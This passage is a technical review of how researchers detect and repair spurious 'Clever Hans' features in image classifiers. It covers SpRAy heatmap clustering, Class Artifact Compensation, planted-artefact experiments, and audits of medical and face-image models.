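The artefact test is part of a larger procedure, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues designed to reduce a network's reliance on a known artefact. Fraunhofer HHI's *Class Artifact Compensation* describes three steps: identify an artefact, build a model of it, and change the classifier to compensate. SpRAy performs the first step. The model built in the second step can add the artefact to an image or to the network's internal activations, so it can be used both to test the classifier and to repair it.

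One version, Augmentative ClArC, continues the network's training with the artefact added to pictures where it would not normally appear, so that the artefact no longer helps to predict the class. Suppose 43.8% of carton pictures have writing on them, compared with 0.1% of the pictures in each of 999 other classes of the same size. A picture with writing is then a carton about 30% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a picture chosen at random. If writing is added until it appears equally often in every class, a picture with writing is a carton only 0.1% of the time.

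Projective ClArC leaves the network's weights alone and changes its activations while it is classifying an image. The researchers first train a simple linear classifier to distinguish activations from images with and without the artefact. This gives a direction v, of length 1, along which the two groups differ. If a is the list of activations for a new image and z is the average for clean images, the corrected activations are

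a′ = a − (vᵀa − vᵀz) · v

The correction sets the amount of "artefact" in an image to the amount in a typical clean one. For example, a layer with two neurons might have the artefact direction v = (0.8, 0.6), activations a = (5, 3) for the new image, and average activations z = (1, 2) for clean images. The component along v is 5.8 for the new image and 2 for the clean average, so the program subtracts 3.8 · v from a and gets a′ = (1.96, 0.72).

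Both neurons lose much of their activation in this example. If the second neuron also responded to the edges of real cartons, the correction has removed some legitimate evidence along with the artefact. Fraunhofer HHI lists a later variant, Reactive ClArC, which applies the projection only under certain conditions to limit such losses.

Anders and colleagues report that ClArC significantly reduced Clever Hans behaviour in models trained on ImageNet, which is useful evidence that the artefact models captured something the networks relied on. The result is less informative about SpRAy, because the repair works the same way however the auditor found the artefact. Better accuracy on pictures with a pasted artefact also does not guarantee that the network ignores every natural version of it, such as a watermark in another size or typeface.

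The repair can address only artefacts that the screening found. Linhardt and colleagues therefore tried to weaken a network's reliance on artefacts without knowing what they were. Their method takes a set of clean images, finds the parts of the network that are hardly active on them, and suppresses those parts. They reasoned that a part that detects watermarks, for example, would be hardly active on images without watermarks.

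Anders and colleagues tested the carton writing on ResNet50, a different network from the one they had screened. The network had to distinguish cartons from crates, envelopes or packets, one pair at a time, first on clean pictures and then with the writing pasted onto all of them. The writing lowered its accuracy on every pair. The version of the method that suppresses combinations of neurons was the most robust repair for crates and packets, while ordinary retraining did better for envelopes.

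For mountain bikes, the researchers used VGG-16 and the class "bicycle-built-for-two". None of the repairs they tried made the network more accurate on framed pictures than it had been originally. The researchers suggest that the frame had so little effect that the loss of useful features outweighed any benefit from the repairs. Like the garbage-truck watermark, the frame around the mountain-bike pictures is a real pattern in the data with a limited effect on the network's answers.

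These tests used 100 pictures per pair of classes, so each picture accounts for one percentage point. Linhardt and colleagues also chose the two artefacts because their effects were easy to reproduce in popular networks. The results therefore do not show how many of the other candidates have reproducible effects.

### The writing on the cartons

The carton artefact has received more attention than any of the others, and later work has revised the account of it in two ways. The first concerns which part of the writing matters. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) separate Chinese characters, usually near the middle of the image, from a web address or timestamp, often in the bottom right corner.

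They consider the corner text an unlikely clue because preprocessing usually crops it away. Standard preprocessing for VGG-16 scales the shorter side of an image to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224, which removes at least 16 pixels along every edge. Someone who searched the original photographs for artefacts might have blamed text that was almost never in the network's input. On PASCAL VOC, preprocessing instead added a border that was not in the photographs.

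Linhardt and colleagues treated the characters and the web address as a single artefact, so their accuracy figures do not separate the two. Repeating the test with only the characters, and again with only the address, would show whether Chormai and colleagues are right about the corner text.

Bykov and colleagues tested how many classes watermarks affect. They copied 998 ImageNet pictures and added seven random characters to the copies at a random position, in Chinese, Latin or Hindi script or in numerals. They ran the pictures through 20 pretrained networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. For each class, they calculated the probability that a random watermarked picture would score higher than a random unmarked one. A probability of 0.5 means the watermark made no consistent difference.

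Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than the other three kinds of text. For Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals, the most responsive classes naturally contain writing, such as "web site" and "book jacket". For Chinese characters, they included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no special connection with text. This is good evidence that the networks learned to associate Chinese characters with these classes from watermarked product pictures, and were not just responding to writing in general.

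Nearly all the networks had some classes that were sensitive to the characters, including 285 of the 1,000 classes in GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. Bykov and colleagues also found classes whose scores consistently fell when the characters appeared, as if the absence of characters counted as evidence for the class. A heatmap would have trouble showing this, because an image without the characters has no mark to highlight.

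Sensitivity in this sense does not show that the classifier gives wrong answers. If the characters raised the "broom" score by a tiny amount in every picture, the comparison could still be near 1 without any label changing, provided the scores did not otherwise vary much. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence about the labels using ImageNet-W, a test set built to measure the watermark's effect. It concludes that nearly every modern vision model relied on the watermark. Bykov and colleagues cite an average performance drop of 10.6% for these models when transparent Chinese characters cover the validation images.

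SpRAy's carton cluster pointed to an artefact that affects many networks, including types that Anders and colleagues had not screened. But SpRAy clusters each class separately, so the carton cluster could not show that brooms and safes had the same problem. Bykov and colleagues discovered this by inserting the characters directly and comparing all 1,000 outputs, which is easy once someone knows what to insert.

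The sensitivity can also persist when developers reuse a network. Bykov and colleagues took DenseNet-161, kept its learned features fixed, and trained a new final layer on a different dataset, Caltech-256. Leaving out the 0.5% of features that responded most to Chinese characters substantially reduced the new classifier's sensitivity to them. Its accuracy did not fall significantly even when they left out 10%.

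Removing one artefact may not make the network rely on the object. Li and colleagues found that shortcuts come in multiples and that mitigating one can make a model rely more on others. After a repair, an auditor would therefore need to compute new heatmaps and repeat the screening, because the original clusters describe strategies that the repaired network may no longer use.

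## Experiments with planted artefacts

Nobody has a complete list of the artefacts in PASCAL VOC or ImageNet, so nobody can say how many SpRAy missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an artefact themselves. They add a mark or a colour to some training images, train a classifier and run SpRAy on it. Since they know which images they changed, they can count how many of those SpRAy grouped together and how many clean images it wrongly included.

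The count means little unless the network learned to use the artefact. If a network ignores a watermark, its heatmaps shouldn't form a watermark group, and a clear one would be a false alarm. Such false alarms are plausible because Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps can highlight a watermark that the network had no reason to use. Researchers therefore need to check without heatmaps whether the network uses the artefact, for example by adding it to every test image and measuring the accuracy again.

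Some researchers plant artefacts to test the people who read heatmaps, but the experiments described here test the grouping.

### Coloured digits

Anders and colleagues planted colours in MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, normally white on black. They made ten versions, one for each digit. In the version for the digit 3, about 20% of the 3s had a distinct colour and every other digit stayed white. They trained a simple convolutional network on each version, so each network could learn to associate a colour with a particular digit.

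To find out which networks had learned this, the researchers coloured every image in the validation set. The networks had scored 98 to 99% on ordinary digits, but some fell to about 10% on coloured ones, roughly what a network gets by giving the same answer every time.

The researchers then ran SpRAy on the heatmaps for the affected digit. They linked each heatmap to its four nearest neighbours, kept two eigenvectors and set the number of clusters to two.

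| Digit | Did the network use the colour? | Did the heatmaps split? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, 7, 9 | Yes. Accuracy fell below 30%, and the network often mistook other coloured digits for this one | Yes, with a high τ |
| 8 | Yes. The network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8 | No, τ was close to zero |
| 1 | The network made comparatively few such mistakes | Yes, with a high τ |
| 2, 4 | Barely or not at all | No |

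The heatmaps for the digit 5 did not split either, but the researchers do not discuss that network separately.

The 8 is the most informative case because the network had learned to treat the colour as a sign of an 8, but the separability score τ did not reveal this. An auditor who took a low τ as reassurance would have approved a faulty network. Anders and colleagues do not explain the miss, but they point out that SpRAy can overlook artefacts a network uses, not only those it ignores.

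The result for the digit 1 is harder to interpret. It may be a false alarm, because LRP scores depend partly on pixel values, so colouring a digit can change its heatmap even if the colour hardly affects the answer. But the coloured 2s and 4s had altered pixel values too, and their heatmaps did not split. Alternatively, the colour may have raised the score for "1", but not by enough to outweigh the shape of a coloured 8. An accuracy test could easily have missed such an effect, as with the garbage-truck watermark. Turning some coloured 1s white and measuring how far the score for "1" fell would help to distinguish these explanations.

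The overall fall in accuracy would have been misleading by itself. Even the network trained with coloured 2s was less accurate when every digit was coloured, but its mistakes did not favour "2". Its accuracy probably fell just because the colour was unfamiliar.

SpRAy found the artefact in five of the six networks that clearly relied on it, not counting the digit 1. This is a good result, but the sample is very small. If the six were a random selection of faulty networks, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The conditions were also favourable. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so around 1,200 had the colour, and the researchers asked for two clusters knowing that there were two kinds of image.

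### A patch on aeroplanes

Anders and colleagues also tested whether a method that doesn't use heatmaps could find a planted artefact. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and made two versions of it with the same 3×3-pixel patch.

In the first version, the patch appeared on 25% of the aeroplanes. This is a Clever Hans artefact, because every picture with the patch is a correctly labelled aeroplane. The second version had a backdoor, a kind of sabotage in which an attacker adds a trigger to training images and changes their labels. The researchers added the patch to 10% of all the images and relabelled each of those as an aeroplane, whatever it showed.

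They trained a network on each version and applied Spectral Signatures, a method Tran and colleagues had developed to detect backdoors. For each class, the method subtracts the average from the network's activations and finds the direction in which they vary most. An image's outlier score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. They then measured how well the scores ranked images with the patch above those without it, where 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The method scored 1.0 on the backdoor and only slightly above 0.5 on the Clever Hans patch.

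The difference is understandable, because a frog labelled as an aeroplane looks nothing like the rest of its class, and the patch is the only thing in the picture that supports the label. The method is detecting the frog more than the patch. An aeroplane with a patch still has wings and sky, so its activations resemble those of other aeroplanes. Most artefacts that auditors worry about are like this patch, in images that otherwise fit their class.

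This is evidence against one activation-based method and a reason to look for something better. It does not show that SpRAy is better, because the researchers did not run SpRAy on either version. The comparison would have been worth making, since SpRAy should be good at detecting a patch that appears in a fixed position in a quarter of a class's images.

Even the contrast between the two versions is harder to interpret than it seems. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class. If the researchers chose the backdoor images evenly from all ten classes, the enlarged aeroplane class had about 9,500 images, and more than half of them had the patch, compared with a quarter in the Clever Hans version. The researchers report the networks' accuracy on clean pictures, 49.1% for the Clever Hans version and 46.6% for the backdoor, but not how the Clever Hans network responded when they added the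 patch to other pictures. If that network had hardly learned the patch, there would have been little trace of it in the activations.

### Ten exceptions in a class of 500

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under much harder conditions. They belong to the Machine Learning Group at the Technical University of Berlin, where some of SpRAy's developers also worked, so this was not an outside replication. Even so, most of their findings about SpRAy were unfavourable.

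Many methods for repairing a classifier require each training image to be labelled according to whether it contains the misleading feature. Papers on these methods usually assume that the labels already exist. Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with SpRAy. This is more demanding than alerting an auditor to a problem, because a cluster containing only half of the affected images may be enough to make an auditor suspicious, but a repair method relies on every label.

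They used five datasets, each with two classes and one misleading feature:

| Dataset | What the classifier should use | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | How opaque an added watermark is |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person has blond hair | Gender, as recorded in the dataset |
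| Camelyon17 | Signs of breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Layers of cells in an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation combined, and the researchers arranged them in two ways. In the symmetric version, almost every image followed the misleading rule. For example, 490 smiling faces had a bold watermark and 10 had a faint one, while 490 unsmiling faces had a faint watermark and 10 had a bold one. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly, 250 and 250, and only the other class had a group of 10. Each group of 10 had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The Follicles dataset was too small to rearrange, so it kept its natural, milder imbalance.

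The networks clearly learned most of the misleading features. On the symmetric version of Squares, the network scored 97.5% on validation images with the same imbalance but 51.1% on a balanced test set. Its accuracy on the worst group was 1.8%. Guessing between two classes would give 50%, so the network must have followed the background almost every time in that group. Worst-group accuracy was 7.3% on the symmetric version of Smiling and 9.2% on that of Camelyon17. For Blond it was 38.2%, which is much weaker evidence that the network relied on gender. If SpRAy finds no gender groups in Blond, this may be partly because the network did not use gender consistently.

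### How many exceptions SpRAy found

Delzer and Bender computed attributions with Concept Relevance Propagation and tried different layers, numbers of eigenvectors and ways of shrinking the heatmaps. They tried four automatic clustering methods, including k-means, but these almost never produced usable labels. They therefore plotted the spectral embedding with t-SNE and UMAP and marked out the groups by hand in ViRelAy.

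They report the size of each group obtained this way and the share of its labels that were correct. The counts in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Dataset and class | Images in the smaller group | Found | Wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark squares | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Squares, symmetric, bright squares | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright squares | 10 | 9 | 0 |
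| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 10 | 6 | 24 |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, healthy | 10 | No usable labels | |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, cancer | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, cancer | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Follicles, early stage | 125 | 70 | 22 |
| Follicles, growing | 114 | 92 | 53 |
| Smiling, asymmetric, smiling | 10 | No usable labels | |
| Blond, both versions | 10 per affected class | No usable labels | |

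SpRAy did very well on Squares, where the misleading feature is simple and fills most of the picture. It did worst on Blond, where the feature is the most complex. The other results were mixed. Among the unsmiling faces, for example, only 6 of the 30 images in the group meant to contain bold watermarks belonged there.

The figures for Follicles should be treated with some caution, because the researchers describe a dataset with 576 growing follicles, but the group sizes they list for that class add up to 774.

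These counts are probably close to the best SpRAy could do on these images. The people drawing the boundaries knew which feature they were looking for, and some groups emerged only after extensive tuning. Delzer and Bender themselves question whether someone without that knowledge could get the same results. An auditor working with an unfamiliar dataset would not know which of many plots to believe.

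### Why the groups fail to form

The size of the groups partly explains the trouble. K-means minimises the spread within clusters, so it can split a large group in two instead of separating a small one. Suppose 490 heatmaps lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and 10 exceptions all sit at 1.5. Putting the exceptions in their own cluster gives a total squared distance from the cluster centres of about 41. Cutting the large group at 0.5 and leaving the exceptions with the nearer half gives about 16, so k-means would make that cut. DBSCAN, which joins points in dense regions and does not favour clusters of similar spread, was the only automatic method that occasionally gave acceptable results.

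The nearest-neighbour graph also limits how small a separate group can be. The minimum is 11 members with the ImageNet setting, and these groups had 10. With 7 neighbours, which is log(500) rounded up, the minimum is 8. Ten exceptions could then just about form a separate group, but only if nearly all of them resembled one another more than they resembled anything else.

A few images are unlikely to form a group when the classifier relies on complex features. A dark background looks much the same in every picture, but a network that recognises gender may use a beard in one photograph, make-up in another and the shape of the chin in a third. The heatmaps of ten blond men might therefore have little in common. With several hundred blond men, each of these cues might occur often enough to form a group.

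Memorisation may have made the exceptions' heatmaps even less alike. In seven of the nine dataset versions, the network classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but often failed on new images of the same kind. It had evidently learned the exceptions individually, so their heatmaps may show details peculiar to each picture instead of a shared strategy, though the researchers did not test this.

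However, imbalance cannot be the whole explanation. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the healthy images were split evenly between the two hospitals, yet only about 67% of their labels were right, compared with 50% for guessing. The cancer class had only 10 exceptions, and SpRAy found 9 of them. Delzer and Bender describe the colour cast as simple but often subtle, which may be why even large groups were hard to separate.

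The watermark result surprised the researchers, since a similar mark had been the standard example of SpRAy's success. One difference is that the copyright tag on the horses was either present or absent, while every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The researchers drew the line between faint and bold at 50%, but watermarks at 49% and 51% look nearly identical, and no clustering method could be expected to separate them. This cannot fully explain the result, because the background brightness in Squares also varied continuously. However, the watermark covered only a small area and could blend into whatever was behind it.

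The individual heatmaps for the faces showed the watermark quite clearly. A bold watermark counted towards "smiling" and against "not smiling". Someone reading a few heatmaps one at a time might well have become suspicious, even though the clustering failed to sort the images correctly. Every face had a watermark, so SpRAy had no unmarked images for contrast.

Sometimes the images formed clear groups, but by a different feature from the one the researchers were looking for. A few of the Camelyon17 images had a black bar across part of the picture, and all of these happened to be in the healthy class. SpRAy grouped them together, and the researchers could not recover the grouping by hospital. In Blond, the images often grouped by background colour.

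The researchers count these as failures because they wanted labels for hospital and gender, but an auditor might consider them discoveries. The black bar was perfectly correlated with one class, so the network may have learned to use it. Nobody planted the bar or the background colours, and the researchers did not test whether the networks depended on them. Planting one artefact in real photographs therefore does not give an accurate count of false alarms, because the photographs may contain other artefacts.

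The choice of layer affected the labels more than any other setting. For Squares, the groups were clearest in an intermediate layer, and the main group broke into fragments in a later one. For the other datasets with usable labels, one of the last layers usually worked best. This fits the pattern that Anders and colleagues saw in ImageNet, but it is only a rough guide. Delzer and Bender still had to find the best layer for each dataset by trial and error.

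The type of plot also mattered. UMAP drew sharper boundaries but tended to split the largest group into several pieces, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect. T-SNE often arranged the images in a smooth progression, such as from dark to bright backgrounds. An auditor could learn something from such a progression, even though it would not yield good labels.

The appearance of the heatmaps did not predict how useful the groups would be. Easy-to-read heatmaps of the faces did not always lead to useful groups, while some poor-looking heatmaps of the squares led to excellent ones. The grouping depends on whether heatmaps in the same group are consistent with one another and different from the rest, which is hard to judge by looking at a few of them.

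### Repairing a network with imperfect labels

Delzer and Bender then used the labels to repair the networks by four methods, first with the true labels and then with the labels from SpRAy. One method retrains the network's last layer on a small balanced set of images, another gives extra weight to the groups on which the network does worst, and two are forms of Class Artifact Compensation. The table gives the average result of the four methods. Accuracy is the mean over four groups of test images, one for each combination of class and misleading feature.

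| Dataset | Before repair (%) | True labels (%) | SpRAy labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 67.9 | 69.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 82.2 | 78.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 62.1 | 58.8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.6 | 74.2 |

The repairs in the table gained an average of 10.6 percentage points with the true labels and 7.8 with SpRAy's imperfect labels, which improved the network in 19 of the 20 cases. But the table excludes the four dataset versions for which SpRAy gave no adequate labels, so these results cover only cases where SpRAy had already worked reasonably well.

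Label quality only partly explains the differences. On the symmetric version of Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet one of the repair methods reached 86.8% with them and 79.6% with the true labels. A gap of seven points can evidently arise by chance. The researchers chose the settings for each repair by its accuracy on the validation images, which included only two from each of the smallest groups, so the measured accuracy for such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

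Wrong labels can do particular damage when they are used to choose between repaired networks. On the symmetric version of Smiling, the same method scored 68.7% with the true labels and 57.0% with SpRAy's. One of the candidates repaired with SpRAy's labels would have done about as well as the network repaired with the true labels, but it was not chosen. The researchers attribute this to mislabelled validation images, which made a worse candidate look better. An auditor with limited time would probably gain more from checking the validation labels by hand than from correcting the much larger training set.

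A fifth repair method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't need these labels. It alters images until the classifier changes its answer, then asks an expert whether the true class has changed too. If the true class hasn't changed, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This method gave the best result on six of the nine dataset versions, even when the others had the true labels. Bender helped to develop it, and the "expert" in these tests was a second network trained on balanced data, which an auditor would not normally have. The result still weakens the case for using SpRAy as a labelling tool when a knowledgeable person can judge the altered images.

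The study is a limited test of SpRAy because the researchers used only ResNet-18 networks and trained them from scratch on very few images. They chose these conditions to resemble medical research, where data are often scarce. The results are weaker evidence of how SpRAy would perform on a class with a thousand images and an artefact in a fifth of them.

### Artefacts that are more common

A study from the year before comes closer to that case. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) planted artefacts in four medical datasets. Lapuschkin was on the team, so people close to the method ran this test too. In one dataset, they added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the images of melanoma, a skin cancer.

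They checked that the networks had learned to associate the circle with melanoma. A ResNet50 network classified 87% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 28% when every image had the circle. The share of other lesions it classified as melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. Since the errors were overwhelmingly in favour of melanoma, the circle was acting as evidence for that class and not merely hiding the lesions.

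When Pahde and colleagues applied SpRAy to ordinary heatmaps, it separated the images with the circle. Images with another artefact, a ruler, were scattered across the whole plot. Dermatologists sometimes place rulers beside a lesion, so this artefact was not planted, and its position varies. The images with rulers formed a group only when the researchers clustered relevance from a late layer, keeping just the highest value in each channel and so discarding its location. The images with the circle also formed a group there, but a more varied one.

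This is the clearest direct evidence that SpRAy has difficulty with artefacts that move, and that clustering inside the network can help. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also planted the ruler. The circle and the ruler differ in shape and frequency as well as position, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of movement.

In a second dataset, the team brightened 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, and SpRAy easily detected the change. A change in brightness has no edges or particular location, so SpRAy can find artefacts other than small marks in a corner. The background brightness in Squares had also been easy to find.

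A third test used electrical recordings of the heart instead of images. The researchers added a constant signal to the first second of one channel in half of the recordings from patients with a thickened heart muscle. The altered recordings formed a coherent group, but it did not stand out as an outlier because it contained half of the class. An auditor who inspected only small, isolated groups would therefore have missed the artefact. Elsewhere, SpRAy failed because the ten exceptions were too few to form a group.

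Pahde and colleagues show these results as plots with the affected images marked. They do not report how many images each group missed or wrongly included, so their results cannot be compared directly with the counts for the smaller datasets. Marking the affected images also makes a group much easier to see than it would be for someone who didn't know it existed.

Hinns and Martens (2025), who work outside Berlin, also raise the problem of movement. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, they argue that if a watermark appears in different places, SpRAy would probably split the images containing it into several clusters, one for each position. That might do little harm if the watermark were common, since an auditor could see it by opening any one of the clusters. But an auditor could miss a rare watermark. If 26 of 1,300 images had a watermark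 in the same corner, they could form a separate group in a graph with 10 neighbours per heatmap. If the watermarks were spread evenly over four corners, each corner would have only six or seven images, too few to form a separate group.

Hinns and Martens built a dataset that could test this, with a watermark in a random corner of zebra pictures, but they used it to test their own method, not SpRAy. Their method uses a second program to divide each picture into named parts, then averages the heatmap over each part. The watermark averaged 0.0135, well above the zebra's mane at 0.0051. Because the parts have names, it doesn't matter where in the picture the watermark is. However, an artefact gets its own score only if the second program recognises it as a part.

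## Audits of medical, plant and face images

Researchers who audit medical and scientific classifiers don't know in advance which artefact to look for, as they would if they had planted one, but they use realistic images and draw on people who know the subject. Only some confirmed what they saw in the heatmaps by altering images or testing the classifier on new ones. Several used LRP without clustering the heatmaps, so their audits are not evidence about SpRAy itself.

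### Alzheimer's disease and the outline of the brain

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head shows the skull and scalp as well as the brain, so many research teams begin by using software to remove everything except the brain, a step called skull-stripping. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) examined how this step affects what a classifier learns. They used 990 scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from the widely used Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) collection.

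The team prepared eight versions of the scans, four with the skull and four without. One version in each set kept the normal shades of grey. For the other three, the team turned every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, black or white according to a brightness threshold. The lowest threshold left little more than an outline, while the higher ones also preserved inner structures such as the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities.

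For each version, the researchers trained a small convolutional network 30 times, with different splits of the data and different starting weights. They kept all of each person's scans in the same part of the split. They also tested the networks on 759 scans from two Austrian studies. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| What the network saw | With skull, ADNI | With skull, Austria | Skull removed, ADNI | Skull removed, Austria |
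|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1 | 72.3 | 81.6 | 72.9 |
| Black and white, low threshold | about 62.5 | 52.5 | 78.1 | 58.5 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7 | 51.9 | 79.6 | 52.2 |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0 | 69.5 | 81.6 | about 68 |

On the ADNI scans, accuracy was about 62.5% with the outline of the head and 78.1% with the outline of the brain. The latter is only 3.5 points below the accuracy with a full grey image of the brain. The contrast between grey and white matter, which also changes in Alzheimer's disease, therefore added little.

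Tinauer and colleagues also compared the networks with McNemar's test, which counts only the scans that one network classified correctly and the other did not. Of up to 270 comparisons between the grey skull-stripped version and its three black-and-white counterparts, only 13 showed a significant difference. This is limited evidence of equal performance, because each test set had only about 300 scans. If one network alone was right on 25 of them and the other alone on 15, their accuracies would differ by more than three points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The averages over 30 runs are more informative, and with the high threshold the average was the same as with the grey images.

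A network trained on grey images doesn't necessarily rely on outlines just because another network can classify them. To check whether it did, the researchers used LRP heatmaps, in which relevance was concentrated at the edge of the brain tissue. The heatmaps for grey skull-stripped scans resembled those for black-and-white skull-stripped scans (correlations of 0.51 to 0.58) much more than those for any version with the skull (0.08 to 0.23). But the most relevant tenth of the voxels overlapped by at most 17% on average, so the networks may not have used quite the same features. A more direct test would be to remove a thin outer layer from the brain in healthy people's images and check whether the network then labelled them as patients.

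LRP may also be unreliable on brain scans. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) tested four versions of LRP on networks that predicted measurements of known brain structures. For the volume of the hippocampus, the LRP heatmaps had false-positive rates of 41% to 72%, while SmoothGrad's rate was close to zero. The accuracy comparisons in the Alzheimer's study do not depend on heatmaps, so this problem affects only the last step of the argument.

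With grey images, skull-stripping raised accuracy by more than ten points on ADNI but by less than one point on the Austrian scans, which are a good test of whether the benefit carries over to new data. Tinauer and colleagues found that skull-stripped brains had systematically different volumes in the two collections, which could explain why the benefit was smaller on the Austrian scans. But volume differences cannot explain every drop in accuracy. With the middle threshold and the skull left in, accuracy fell from 72.7% on ADNI to 51.9% on the Austrian scans, even though the volumes in those images were similar across the collections. The Austrian patients and controls also came from separate studies, which may have affected the results.

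SpRAy played only a minor part in this audit. The researchers clustered the heatmaps of patients and controls together, and the clusters matched the diagnoses only for the high-threshold images that included the skull. One of these clusters had relevance on the skull, which the researchers called an unexpected way to recognise Alzheimer's disease. They had suspected skull-stripping from the start, and most of the evidence against it came from the accuracy comparisons.

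It is debatable whether the brain's outline is a bad feature. Tinauer and colleagues call the networks' reliance on it a Clever Hans effect, but brains shrink in Alzheimer's disease, and doctors already use brain volume to help diagnose it. The stronger objection is that the outline depends on the software that draws it and may shift between hospitals, so a network that relies on shrinkage could be medically reasonable and still fail on scans from elsewhere.

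### A network trained to have better heatmaps

The same team gave SpRAy a larger role in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025). The study used R2* maps, a type of MRI image whose values closely follow the iron concentration in grey matter. It included 226 scans of 117 Alzheimer's patients and 226 scans of 219 healthy people. Iron often builds up in patients' basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, so the researchers expected a good classifier to rely on that region.

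The researchers trained one network on the unaltered maps, a second on skull-stripped maps, and a third on unaltered maps with a penalty for placing relevance outside the brain. Average accuracy was 64.2%, 77.0% and 75.9% respectively. They then warped the heatmaps to fit a standard brain and clustered them. Only the penalised network's clusters matched the diagnoses. One cluster consisted entirely of patients and had more relevance in the right basal ganglia. Another consisted mostly of healthy people and had equal relevance on both sides, while a third was mixed.

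Tinauer and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty helped the network learn more biologically meaningful patterns. The penalty rewarded relevance anywhere in the brain, so it did not specifically favor the basal ganglia. But the researchers did not test whether changing the iron values there would change the diagnosis, or try the networks on another collection. Each test set had only about 68 scans, too few to settle whether the second or third network was more accurate.

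Warping also merged several groups that the skull-stripped network's heatmaps had formed in their original positions. The researchers warn that this step may hide features that depend on position. If patients tended to lie differently in the scanner, for example, warping could remove that clue from the heatmaps while the classifier continued to use it. An auditor should therefore cluster both the original and the warped heatmaps.

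### Plasters on skin and collars on faces

Anders and colleagues applied Class Artifact Compensation, their method for repairing classifiers, to two collections with known artefacts. Because they knew what to look for, the results are more informative about the repair than about SpRAy's ability to discover faults.

The first collection, ISIC 2019, contains photographs of skin lesions. Some show brightly coloured plasters (band-aids), and all of these belong to the class of benign moles. A classifier that treats a plaster as a sign of a benign mole could miss a skin cancer beside one. Anders and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 network on the skin photographs, and it reached 82.15% accuracy on held-out images.

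They then found a direction in the network's activations that separated photographs with plasters from those without. Adding this direction at the fourth layer raised the average probability of "mole" from 0.51 to 0.94 and lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30. Projective ClArC, the version of the repair that removes an artefact's direction without retraining, brought them back to 0.52 and 0.96.

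The researchers added and removed the same direction, so the near-perfect recovery is not evidence that the repair removed the influence of plasters. In the earlier two-neuron example, with v = (0.8, 0.6), the repair changed activations of (5, 3) to (1.96, 0.72). Adding 10 · v first gives (13, 9), which the repair also changes to (1.96, 0.72). The same would happen with any direction, whatever it represented. At the input layer, adding the direction lowered the probability of "mole" to 0.00, so the direction clearly did not represent a feature of moles there, yet the repair still undid most of the change.

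Anders and colleagues recognised this problem and used heatmaps to check what the direction represented. At the tenth layer, the heatmaps highlighted the plasters, and the lesion gained relevance after the repair. At the fourth layer, some of the relevance fell on the mole, so the repair could remove legitimate evidence. They showed heatmaps for three photographs. A much better test would be to paste plasters onto photographs of skin cancers and count the missed cancers before and after the repair.

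Pahde and colleagues later provided better evidence about clustering on the same collection. They clustered relevance from inside a network and found a group in which every image contained a plaster. They also clustered the network's channels instead of the images, and found channels that responded to rulers, hair and a bluish tint. Even an incomplete group can be useful, because an auditor can use it to find a direction for the artefact and rank the remaining images along it. The researchers used this ranking to find rulers and, in chest X-rays, pacemakers that the existing artefact labels had missed.

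Anders and colleagues repaired a second collection, Adience, which contains photographs of faces. Their VGG-16 network classified gender with 94.02% accuracy but treated shirt collars as evidence for "male". They used hand-picked photographs of men with and without collars to find a collar direction.

Removing this direction at the tenth layer corrected 8.4% of the network's errors on men and 3.1% of its errors on women. It also introduced errors on 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women the network had classified correctly. The new errors outnumbered the corrections because most of the original answers were right. In a test set of 500 men and 500 women with a 6% error rate for each, removing the direction would correct about three errors and introduce about six.

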